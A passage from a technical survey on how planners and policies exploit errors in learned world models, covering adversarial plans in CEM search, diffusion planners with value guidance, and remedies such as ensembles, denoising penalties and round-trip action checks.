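The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. With η = 0.01 and m = 1, the limit is 11 steps. The robot's horizon is 100, and the model's estimate for each road is off by about 50. With a horizon of 10, the wrong road would still score higher in the model, but the difference would be only 0.83.

No tighter general limit is possible, although most models will do better than the worst case. In two exploitable examples in the paper, with values of at most 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with the theorem's limits of 8.79 and 8.52.

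### Whether training reaches the reversed pair

The theorems prove that a reversed pair exists. A designer ends up with a bad policy only if training moves from the better policy in such a pair to the worse one, and the theorems don't establish how often that happens.

Training doesn't usually take the most harmful step available. If the real and predicted slopes differ in direction by 10 degrees, the model ranks some nearby pairs of policies in the wrong order, but a small step in the predicted direction still gains about 98% as much real value as the best step of the same length. Problems are likely to come later, when the policy is about as good as it can be in reality. The real slope is then nearly flat, but the predicted slope may not be, so further training mostly fits the policy to the model's errors. In best-of-N selection with reward models, true quality similarly rose at first and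 then fell.

How much a policy exploits its world model depends on where training starts, how long it runs and which algorithm it uses. In the Doom experiments, training exploited the simulation badly at low temperatures. At τ = 1.15, it produced a controller that beat the leaderboard, even though the simulation failed to maintain the correct number of monsters.

### Going back to real data

One round of data collection and training was enough in Doom, but Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating the whole process for harder tasks. The agent plays the real game, the designers retrain the world model on the new recordings, the controller trains in the improved model, and the agent plays again.

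*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3, an agent that runs this loop continuously. Its world model, actor and critic train while the agent acts in its environment, and each training batch starts with the newest recordings. The actor trains on imagined sequences of only 16 steps, each starting from a situation the agent has actually encountered. The critic estimates the rewards after those steps, so its errors can still affect the actor, but it trains partly on rewards from real recordings.

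The actor reads the world model's internal state, as the Doom controller did, yet it matched or beat specialized methods across more than 150 tasks using the same settings throughout. If it learned to put out fireballs in imagined play, it would soon try this in the real game and die, and later training would include the recording. Access to the internal state is evidently not disastrous when the actor is repeatedly tested in the real environment.

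The safe-horizon theorem can't explain this success. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, which gives a horizon of about 333 steps. Even if its tasks met the theorem's assumptions, prediction errors would have to be below about one in 110,000 to rule out reversals larger than 1.

Sommer and Schilling tested the remedy on their cube task by running the trained planner, collecting its attempts, including the failures, retraining the world model on them and then retraining the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. Missed grasps that the model counted as successes became much rarer, but exploitation didn't disappear, and Sommer and Schilling couldn't say when it would come back.

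*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a frozen world model with one that keeps learning, using a physical robot that pulls wooden blocks out of a Jenga tower. The world model first learned from expert demonstrations, so it had little data on how an unskilled policy fails and might predict that a block would stay upright when it should topple. In the full system, where the model kept learning from the robot's latest attempts, the robot succeeded in 104 of 150 trials, against 97 with the frozen model. A difference of seven trials could easily be luck. The robot also made contact with the right block 89% of the time instead of 79%, which is better evidence that the updates helped. Even with the frozen model, the policy did far better than one that had only imitated experts, which succeeded 49% of the time.

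Other recent robot systems use similar corrections. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the world model because a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. *WoVR* (2026) reports that long simulated attempts can end in success where real ones would fail, so it starts some attempts near decisive moments, such as states where the current policy has failed. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a network that scores how unreliable each simulated attempt is. Because this network is also an evaluator, training may come to favor the errors it misses.

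Real data corrects an error only after the agent has acted on it. This can work in a game, which can restart after the player dies, but the robot on the hill road can't learn from an error that wrecks it. New recordings alone also don't correct value errors.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore tried to do without new real attempts. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the game itself. Several features of its training limit exploitation:

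- Simulated play starts from situations in the recordings.
- A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy that learned by imitating the human players.
- Training uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, and ignores by how much. A hugely overrated outcome therefore counts no more than a slightly overrated one.
- The world model learns its predictions from an ordinary sample of the recordings, without extra weight on successful play, because extra weight would make it too optimistic.

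Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its games, against 11% for an agent built by adapting a large pretrained model to imitate the human players. It found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 games, the first agent to do so without any practice in the real game. The penalty helps provide the coverage that the Doom controller lacked by discouraging the policy from leaving the kind of play in the world model's training data. The penalty also makes it harder for the agent to discover a way of playing that no human in the recordings tried.

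## Planning by search over a latent world model

A planner can also search for a new plan each time it faces a problem. In this approach, called outside search, an ordinary algorithm uses the world model's predictions to decide which action sequences to try next.

### The reactor and the floating humanoid

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of planning as "an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model," where "forward model" means world model.

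They demonstrated the problem on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The task was to raise output from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour while keeping the pressure below 3,000 kilopascals, the point at which the plant shuts down. They trained a network on about half a million steps of operation under a conventional controller. Then an optimizer used the network's gradients to plan the valve settings for the next 30 hours. It adjusted these 900 settings (three valves at 300 moments) 10,000 times.

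The finished plan switched the valves abruptly. When Boney and colleagues ran it in the simulator, the results were far from the network's predictions, and the pressure went over the limit. The conventional controller had presumably never moved the valves like that, so the network had no data on what would happen.

*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever et al., 2021) compared planning with learned models to planning with the true simulator on five simulated bodies. With the true simulator, the planner's predicted reward rarely exceeded the reward it received. With a learned model of a humanoid, the planner found a series of movements that the model predicted would leave the humanoid floating in midair.

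In another task, the agent had to swing a ball on a string into a cup, and the planner tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model predicted collisions between the ball and the cup correctly for ordinary sequences of actions, but the planner found a sequence for which the model failed to predict the collision. Lutter and colleagues also found that a model's average prediction error was a poor guide to how well an agent could plan with it. In two of the tasks, training the model on longer predictions kept lowering the error after the agent's reward had started to fall.

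### The cross-entropy method

More recent planners often use a latent world model. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and the model predicts the next latent state instead of the next image. The user supplies an image of the goal. A plan's score is the distance between its predicted final state and the goal's latent state, and lower is better. The evaluator consists of only the world model and this distance, with no learned value function.

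Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied how often search over such models ends in an adversarial plan. They mainly tested a search algorithm called the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works as follows:

1. It starts with a normal distribution over the possible values of each action in the plan.
2. It draws 300 action sequences from these distributions.
3. The world model predicts the final state for each sequence, which gives its cost.
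4. It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
5. It refits the distributions to those 30, so that the next samples will resemble them.
6. After 30 iterations of steps 2 to 5, it returns the mean of the distributions as the plan.

The planner scores 9,000 candidates in total, but the selection compounds from batch to batch, as in Turner's planning loop. Keeping the best tenth of a batch is about 3.3 bits of selection, so thirty iterations could add up to roughly 100 bits, equivalent to picking one plan out of 10³⁰.

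The method can also converge on an error that affects few of its first samples. Suppose the delivery robot uses this method, and five of the first 300 routes cut across a corner of the rail yard. The world model overrates all five, so they are among the 30 routes the planner keeps. More of the next 300 routes will cross the yard, and some will cross more of it.

### Longer searches, worse plans

In the Wall task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. Tian and colleagues ran CEM on 148 Wall problems with the publicly released world model DINO-WM. After every iteration, they executed the planner's current plan from the same initial state.

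Success rose to 0.56 after 11 search iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the true cost, which uses the image the agent actually ends up seeing, began to rise after the 11th iteration.

The effect was milder with LeWM, another released model. The success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, a navigation task.

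This is partly because the predicted cost tracks the true cost less closely as the search goes on. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from single iterations on the Wall task. At iteration 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly based on the model's errors.

To measure how often a planner gives up a working plan for a bad one, they defined its adversarial rate:

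adversarial rate = (problems solved at some iteration but not by the final plan) / (problems solved at some iteration)

On Wall, CEM found a working plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 (52%) of those 122. In all 61 cases that allowed a comparison, the final plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier plan that worked.

Tian and colleagues measured the rate for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some combinations used MPPI, a planner that averages its samples, giving more weight to those with lower costs. The rate was between 14% and 68% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six.

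The planner has 30 chances to solve a problem and only one to lose it, so a plan that shifts between narrow success and narrow failure can raise the rate even when the model has no serious error. This effect is probably small, because the planners with rates near zero had the same 30 chances. The rate also ignores problems that the planner never solves.

Replanning makes up for many of these failures. If the agent can execute a plan, see where it ended up and plan again, CEM solves 88% of the Wall problems by the second plan. In this version of the test, each search also stops after ten iterations, before the plans start to get worse.

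### Familiar actions and familiar predictions

These failures are the clearest evidence about weak selection, because the same planner with the same model did better when it searched less. They also show how hard it is to tell whether a plan is on-distribution.

On Wall, some failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data. Clipping every action to the range of the data lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% of solved problems. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range before clipping, and the rate stayed at 16% afterward. The Cube plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, so a coverage test that checks each action separately would have passed nearly all of them.

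Tian and colleagues also measured how far the predicted final state of each adversarial plan was from the nearest state in the training data. For all but one of these plans on Wall and 95% of them on Cube, it was as close as a real image would be. This makes sense, because the planner had spent 30 iterations making the predicted final state resemble the goal, which is an ordinary image.

They then tested whether any score could separate the failing plans from the successful ones. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a random failing plan is scored as more suspicious than a random successful one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

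| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of predicted final state from training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

This is a problem for a planner that relies on its own model to notice when a plan is too good to be true. Turner's reflective agent could still refuse to search for so long, because it only needs to know that long searches go wrong. But once the search had produced a plan, the model's prediction would give the agent little reason to suspect the plan.

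### A labelling error behind the Wall failures

Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to a mistake in the training data. The data include images and the agent's position. For every unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, so it predicted changes in position that were half as large as the real ones. Its error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake.

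The adversarial plans exploited this with actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues trained the model further on positions corrected with the simulator, CEM's success rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and its adversarial rate fell to 5%. Further training on the original labels hardly helped.

The study's most dramatic result therefore comes from a faulty dataset. Four of the seven high rates are on Wall, so the list of 13 may make adversarial plans look more common than they are with clean data. But high rates also appeared on Cube and Reacher, where the agent controls a jointed arm. The mistake is also the kind of blind spot designers have to worry about, since they released the data and the model without noticing it.

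### Keeping plans near the data

Boney and colleagues' remedy for the reactor was to penalize unfamiliar plans. They added noise to short stretches of the training data, each containing both actions and measurements, and trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder, to remove the noise. For a noisy stretch x, the ideal output of such a network is

g(x) = x + σ² ∇ log p(x)

where σ is the size of the noise, p(x) is how common such stretches are in the noisy data, and ∇ log p(x) is the direction in which they become more common fastest. The network therefore moves an unfamiliar stretch towards familiar ones and leaves a typical one almost unchanged. The planner subtracts a multiple of ‖g(x) − x‖², the squared size of that change, from the plan's predicted reward.

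With the penalty, the reactor plan reached the new output in about ten hours, much faster than the conventional controller, and the predictions stayed close to what happened. On Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the penalty raised CEM's average reward from 10,955 to 12,967. A gradient-based planner failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it. On the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, the planner didn't exploit the model even without the penalty, and adding it made little difference.

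The penalty directly enforces coverage, but it can limit how much the agent learns. When Boney and colleagues used it throughout training, the simulated runner learned to run within a few attempts but stopped improving after about ten. They attribute this to a lack of exploration, because an agent that avoids unfamiliar plans collects little data about them.

They also noticed that any network that judges whether a plan is familiar makes mistakes too, and the planner may exploit those instead. They expected denoising networks to avoid this because these networks learn the direction towards familiar data rather than a score.

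### Using several models

Another common safeguard is an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The planner can average their predictions or penalize plans on which they disagree. The models should make different mistakes where they have little data, so an error in one won't be enough to make a plan look good.

Lutter and colleagues found that averaging over an ensemble of models doubled the reward in the ball-and-cup task and raised it by up to 20% in other tasks. Using more than five models added little. The humanoid still floated, and they concluded that ensembles weren't enough to prevent model exploitation.

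Tian and colleagues raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.61 by penalizing disagreement among five models, a much smaller gain than correcting the labels gives. If all five models learned from the same faulty positions, they would agree that a large action moves the agent only half as far as it does, so the penalty would miss the error.

### Training the model on difficult cases

Designers can also change the model instead of the planner. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to do this with DINO-WM.

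One method, adversarial training, finds the small changes to a recorded state and action that most increase the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original next state despite those changes. This makes the model's predictions vary more smoothly, so a planner gains less from tiny adjustments. The other method runs the planner, executes its plans in the simulator and trains the model on the actual outcomes.

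Adversarial training helped gradient-based planners a lot. For one, success without replanning rose from 54% to 82% on PushT (pushing a T-shaped block into place), from 24% to 70% in a maze, and from 10% to 34% on Wall.

The results for CEM were mixed. Success rose from 78% to 94% on PushT but fell from 90% to 88% in the maze. On Wall, Parthasarathy and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original model's published success rate of 74%. They measured 32%, and 30% after adversarial training. Training on simulated results raised the rate to 54%.

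This pattern fits the labelling error that Tian and colleagues later found. Slightly changing a recorded step still trains the model to predict the wrong position recorded for it, whereas the simulator may supply the right one. But training on simulated results also lowered CEM's success in the maze to 62%, so it isn't a reliable fix either.

### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' own fix is called the round-trip check. They trained a small network on real images to estimate the actions that led from one state to the next. During planning, this network estimates actions from the states that the world model predicts, and the planner penalizes a plan whose actions don't match these estimates.

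For example, suppose the actions in a Wall plan add up to 20 units, but the predicted states resemble a move that took only 10 units in the recordings. The actions and the prediction don't match, so at least one can't be trusted.

The world models in the study predict one state for every five actions, so the individual actions cannot be recovered. For example, moving right by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 leads to the same place as moving right by 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, its estimates explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while a network that estimated the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

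The planner then minimizes

predicted cost + λ × mismatch

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a good plan has 0.3. The planner will prefer the good plan if λ times the difference in mismatch is more than 0.2. The check doesn't need to identify bad plans reliably. It only needs to count against them strongly enough to change which candidates the planner keeps.

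On Wall, this raised the success of CEM's final plan from 0.39 to 0.76 and lowered its adversarial rate from 52% to 10%, without any correction to the labels. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. The table gives the results for all 13 combinations, without replanning. (MPPI's success figures are for a sampled plan, and its adversarial rates are for the mean plan.)

| Adversarial rate | Task | World model | Planner | Success alone | Success with check |
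|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 52% | Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 47% | Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 32% | Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 17% | Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 16% | Cube | LeWM | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 14% | Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 8% | PushT | LeWM | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 7% | TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 |
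| 7% | TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 6% | PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0% | PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0% | PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check can only detect a mismatch between actions and predicted movement. If the delivery robot plans to drive 100 meters east across the rail yard, and its world model predicts that it will end up 100 meters further east, the two match. The check does not detect that the prediction leaves out the fence.

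The backward network's training on real images also matters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ATM* that a rule that easily recovers actions from a model's predicted states can fail on real ones. The model receives the action as an input, so its predictions can contain traces of the action that are unrelated to how the world changes. A backward network trained on predicted states might learn to use those traces and accept bad plans.

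The planner searches for plans that satisfy both the world model and the check, so a longer search might find plans that exploit errors in both. There is some sign of this on Wall, where the success rate with the check fell from 0.76 after 30 iterations to 0.65 after 60. On Cube and TwoRoom, the longer search made little difference.

### Six planners that rarely lost a solution

The six combinations with low adversarial rates used the same kinds of search as the others, including CEM on the PushT and maze tasks with DINO-WM, where the rate was zero. Strong selection by an outside planner therefore produces adversarial plans only if the model also contains errors that the search can reach and that are large enough to make a bad plan score higher than a good one.

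Some plans fail without exploiting an error in the world model. *IMWM* (2026) describes a test that replaced the world model's predictions with perfect ones. CEM still failed on some problems because it never found a good plan.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated search failures from scoring failures by using problems with a known solution. If the model gives the known solution a lower cost than every plan the planner tried, the search missed it. Otherwise, the failure comes from the model's scores.

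On PushT, most failures came from the search. With DINO-WM, CEM failed 34 of 96 problems, and in 29 of those the model scored the known solution better than anything CEM had tried. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the same kind of model scored at least one of CEM's candidates as well as or better than the known solution in all 67 failures. The cost itself was a good measure there, separating successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when Jia and colleagues applied it to the real outcomes, but the AUROC was only 0.54 when they applied it to the predicted ones.

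A larger search should help in the first situation but not in the second. When Jia and colleagues gave CEM four times as many candidates with DINO-WM, the number of PushT problems it solved rose from 62 to 70, while the number of Metaworld problems it solved fell from 45 to 43 out of 112. With another model, JEPA-WM, the Metaworld number rose from 27 to 34, though that could be chance.

Another experiment deliberately made the PushT models worse by storing their numbers less precisely, while keeping the tasks and the planner the same. The scores caused 22% of DINO-WM's failures at full precision, 80% at six bits per number, and all of them at three bits. This is good evidence that the low adversarial rates on PushT depend on the model being accurate, so a planner that is safe with one model can start exploiting a slightly worse one.

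The two studies' findings on Wall seem to conflict, but both can be true. Jia and colleagues attribute most of CEM's failures there to the search, because in 19 of 25 the model scored a path through the door higher than the best plan CEM had found. CEM may replace a working plan with one the model overrates, while missing a third plan that the model would have scored higher still.

### What changes when the proposals come from data

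This is limited evidence about a planner that shares its evaluator's world model, because the learned model serves only as the evaluator here. CEM's first proposals are random, and later ones depend only on which earlier ones scored well, so nothing in the algorithm favors the kinds of plan in the training data. The Wall results show only what happens when coverage is missing and selection is strong.

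Some of the same researchers' other experiments come closer. On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues replaced CEM's candidates with 100 stretches of recorded demonstrations and used the same DINO-WM model to select one. This method solved 78 of the 112 problems, while CEM solved 45. Choosing demonstrations that ended with the robot's hand in the right place helped somewhat, but the method still solved 71 without that information.

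The improvement came mostly from the proposals. In another test with 30 demonstrations per problem, the model's choice worked half the time and a random choice worked 45% of the time, although 95% of the problems had at least one working demonstration. So familiar proposals prevented the worst mistakes but didn't make the evaluator accurate.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *CriticJEPA*, using a simulated robot in a maze. They kept the world model fixed and gave it eight candidate plans at a time from one of three sources: long gradient-based searches, recorded actions from similar situations, or a generator trained on the world model's own training data to propose plans for a given goal. They then executed every plan from the same starting state.

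| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and real ranking | Average underestimate of the error | Real error of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | −0.03 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Learned generator | 0.28 | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The error here is the distance between where a plan ends and its target. The model's rankings were useless for plans that came from the search and moderately useful for the others. This may be partly because the search had already removed every plan with a poor predicted result, which left less to rank. But that can't explain why the model underestimated the error so much more for plans from the search.

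This is the best support so far for Foster's side of the argument, because the same evaluator was far less wrong about plans from a generator that had learned from the same data. But familiarity isn't enough to make a plan good. The model ranked the recorded actions best, yet they led to the worst results because they suited the robot's situation but weren't chosen for its goal.

The generator in that experiment was still a separate network. In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained part of the world model to generate actions that lead towards a goal, and started CEM from those actions. Average success over four tasks was 96%, compared with 86% for the model they built on, though they had also improved how the model learned to predict. CEM then ran as usual, so later iterations could still move the plan away from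 anything the model would have generated.

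## Diffusion planners, in which the model itself proposes the plan

A diffusion planner uses the same network to propose plans and to model the world, so planning with it is a form of self-sampling. Liu and colleagues' maze experiment used a separate network for each.

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced Diffuser, an early planner of this kind, in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. They observed that when a separate optimizer searches for plans using a learned model, the results often resemble adversarial examples more than good plans. They concluded that learned models may not suit ordinary optimizers, so they moved as much of the planning as possible into the model, making sampling from the model and planning with it almost the same thing.

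### From noise to a plan

Diffuser represents a plan as a table in which each column holds the state and action for one time step. For the delivery robot, one column might contain its position at a street corner and a left turn, and the next column its position after the turn.

To train the network, Janner and colleagues took tables of recorded behavior, added random noise and had the network predict the noise. The noisy table is

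τᵢ = √αᵢ τ₀ + √(1 − αᵢ) ε

where τ₀ is the recorded table, ε is the noise, and αᵢ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level i rises. The trained network can then make a plan out of nothing but noise:

1. The planner fills a table with random numbers.
2. The network estimates the noise in the table, and the planner removes a little of it.
3. The planner overwrites the first state with the robot's actual state.
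4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.
5. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from the new state.

If the robot has to reach a particular place, the planner also overwrites the last state with that place, and the network fills in a route between the first state and the last.

No step checks that the planned actions would lead to the planned states. The network has learned only which actions and states go together in the recordings. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and tested over 6,000 diffusion models for *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* They found that generating only the states and computing the actions with a second network works better on tasks with complicated robot bodies.

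### Adding a value function

Samples from the network resemble the recorded behavior, including its mistakes. To get better plans, Diffuser aims to draw each plan τ with probability proportional to

p(τ) × exp(J(τ)/T)

where p(τ) is the probability that the network would generate the plan anyway, J(τ) is the plan's predicted total reward, and T is a temperature. (Diffuser's own formula has T = 1.) A separate network predicts J from noisy tables. Janner and colleagues trained it on the same recordings as the diffusion model, so the two networks have the same gaps in their data.

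The value enters at every denoising step. Normally, the planner draws the next, slightly cleaner table from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. With guidance, it shifts the mean to

μ + ω Σ ∇J(μ)

where ∇J(μ) is the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest and ω sets the strength of the guidance. A larger ω corresponds to a lower T. As with a trained actor, counting the finished plans understates the selection pressure.

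Without p(τ), this would be the formula that the forum's ThermodynamicBot uses. To see what p(τ) adds, suppose the delivery robot is choosing between a street route that scores 8 and the rail yard route, which has an inflated score of 9.5. Suppose also that the network generates the street route 1,000 times as often.

| T | Odds from the scores alone | Odds with the learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yard, 4.5 to 1 | street, 223 to 1 |
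| 0.5 | yard, 20 to 1 | street, 50 to 1 |
| 0.2 | yard, 1,800 to 1 | yard, 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.1 | yard, 3.3 million to 1 | yard, 3,300 to 1 |

The route with the higher prior remains more probable as long as the difference in scores, divided by T, is less than the logarithm of the prior odds. Here ln 1,000 is about 6.9, so the street route remains more probable until T falls to about 0.22. At T = 1, the yard route would overtake it only if its score were more than 6.9 points higher. Lowering T increases the effect of the inflated score without changing the effect of the prior.

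### The first results

Janner and colleagues tested Diffuser on mazes, using recordings of a controller moving between random places. On a scale where a reference expert scores 100, Diffuser averaged 119.5 over three mazes. IQL, a method that learns from recordings without a world model, averaged 47.0, and MPPI, the search method that averages its samples, averaged 16.2.

The comparison with MPPI provides little evidence about adversarial plans, because MPPI used the maze's true dynamics and had no model errors to exploit. It failed because good routes are long and hard to find by search. The comparison also didn't test whether Diffuser avoids plans with inflated scores, because Diffuser generated its maze plans by fixing the start and goal, without a value function.

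Diffuser did use value guidance in the locomotion tests, where simulated bodies had to run or hop. It averaged 77.5 over nine datasets, about the same as IQL (77.0) and well above a policy that just copied the recordings (51.9). Two methods that trained a policy inside a learned dynamics model averaged 42.1 and 72.9.

In another, more informative test, Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only as a dynamics model and used MPPI to search over it. The result was no better than random behavior. They concluded that Diffuser's success came from combining modelling with planning, not from more accurate predictions.

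*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) reports a similar comparison. Its planner, GTP, takes candidate action sequences from a diffusion model and scores them with separate learned models of dynamics, reward and value. A second version replaced the diffusion model with CEM's normal distributions and kept the dynamics and value models. Average return fell from 5,546 to 288 on a two-legged walker and from 7,369 to 5,103 on a four-legged one. On a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block using camera images, success fell from 99% to 33%.

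So the source of the proposals matters a great deal, even with the same kind of evaluator. But neither experiment compared predicted with actual reward, so in some of the failures the planner may have failed to find a good plan rather than choosing an adversarial one. For instance, the walker may have scored very low because random action sequences mix attempts that end in a fall with attempts that don't, which blurs the signal that an attempt has ended.

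Lu and colleagues' own planner has since surpassed Diffuser's scores. It averaged 163.6 on the mazes. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze, it averaged 83.2, compared with 13.3 for Diffuser.

### What strong guidance does to a plan

Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, found a flaw in how Diffuser's value network guides denoising. Halfway through denoising, a plan is still partly noise and could become many different finished plans. Sampling exactly from the formula with T = 1 requires the logarithm of the average of exp(J) over those finished plans, but Diffuser's network learns the average of J.

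Suppose a half-finished plan is equally likely to end up with a score of 0 or 10. The network outputs 5, but the correct figure is about 9.3. The planner follows the slope of this figure, so it can move the plan in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount. Lee and Choi prove that for some half-finished plans, the error in the slope is at least proportional to √d, where d is the number of entries in the table, so longer plans and more complicated bodies make the error worse. A value network could score every finished plan correctly and still guide half-finished plans badly.

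Lee and Choi link this error to plans that go outside the training data and pass through walls. Diffuser did produce such routes in their tests, especially in the largest maze. But those tests gave the planner only a start and a goal, so they are weak evidence that value guidance caused the bad routes. They suggest instead that a planner's samples can be impossible to carry out even without value guidance.

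Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, isolate the effect of guidance in a case that can be solved exactly. The generator's samples follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target. With guidance strength λ = 1/T and λσ² = 2, exact sampling from the formula moves the average 80% of the way to the target and keeps a fifth of the variance. A common shortcut, which estimates the effect of each step from a single possible outcome, moves the average 28% past the target and keeps less than 2% of the variance. Using more outcomes per step shrinks these errors very slowly.

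The reward in this example has no errors, yet the guided samples end up far from where the formula would put them. The formula's T is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a real planner favors high scores, and the safe rows of the rail yard table may be less safe in practice.

The same shortcut has the opposite fault when samples fall into two very different kinds. Suppose half the samples are good and half are bad, and the reward is constant within each kind. Exact sampling would nearly always give a good sample, but guidance has no reward gradient to follow, so the chance of a good sample stays at one half. Drawing seven samples and keeping the best gives a good one over 99% of the time. In planning, guidance can therefore improve the details of a bus route without switching to a better plan that uses the train.

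Both results concern simple distributions, and Dandapanthula and Boffi's larger experiments were on images. The evidence from robots is less exact but supports the same conclusion. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) describes how strong gradients for avoiding obstacles can push a plan off the data, so that it satisfies the safety rule but requires movements the robot can't make. With *DynaGuide* (2025), stronger guidance increased success up to a point, beyond which it made the robot's behavior unstable. *CAPE* (2025) reports that guidance doesn't prevent collisions if it starts too late, and can over-correct and produce unfamiliar movements if it starts too early.

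A feasible plan can also be overrated. *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which Diffuser's guide overestimates a plan's value and steers towards a worse part of the environment. It proposes taking long-term rewards into account. Keeping the plan closer to the data would not necessarily help, because the data may contain plenty of behavior that leads there.

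### Holding guided plans near the data

Lee and Choi's remedy, LoMAP, corrects the plan after each guided step. It estimates the finished plan, finds the most similar recorded trajectories, and adds noise to them. It then finds the main directions in which these noisy trajectories differ and keeps only the part of the plan that lies along those directions. The plan can therefore change only in ways that similar recordings vary.

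On AntMaze, this raised Diffuser's average from 13.3 to 34.2. The score of a two-level planner, which generates intermediate goals and then the movements between them, rose from 55.3 to 86.7. Before the change, many of that planner's intermediate goals had led through walls. On the locomotion tasks, where Diffuser already did fairly well, the average rose only from 77.5 to 82.8.

LoMAP nearly enforces the premise of coverage directly, but it depends on choosing good neighbors. For example, blending two recorded routes that pass a wall on opposite sides could in principle produce a route through the wall.

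Dandapanthula and Boffi weaken the guidance early in denoising, when the outcome is most uncertain, and increase it to full strength by the end. With λσ² = 2, it would start at a fifth of full strength. In the simple case of a single normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, this gives exactly the right samples without extra computation.

Another approach keeps the denoising network fixed and changes the noise it starts from. In *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose starting noise that leads to high-value plans, with a penalty for departing from ordinary random noise. If each starting noise leads to exactly one plan, this is equivalent to penalizing plans for departing from the data. The planner needs only one sample, whereas picking the best of 500 or 5,000 samples tended to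 select unfamiliar plans with inflated values.

Some methods use no separate evaluator at this stage. In classifier-free guidance, the network learns to remove noise both with and without a label, such as the total reward of the recorded attempt. To plan, the planner sets the label to a high reward and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022) used this method, with reduced randomness, to recover the best behavior in a dataset of mostly mediocre attempts. The method has no value network whose errors a plan could exploit, but Ki and colleagues point out that plans become unreliable when the chosen label is too different from those in training.

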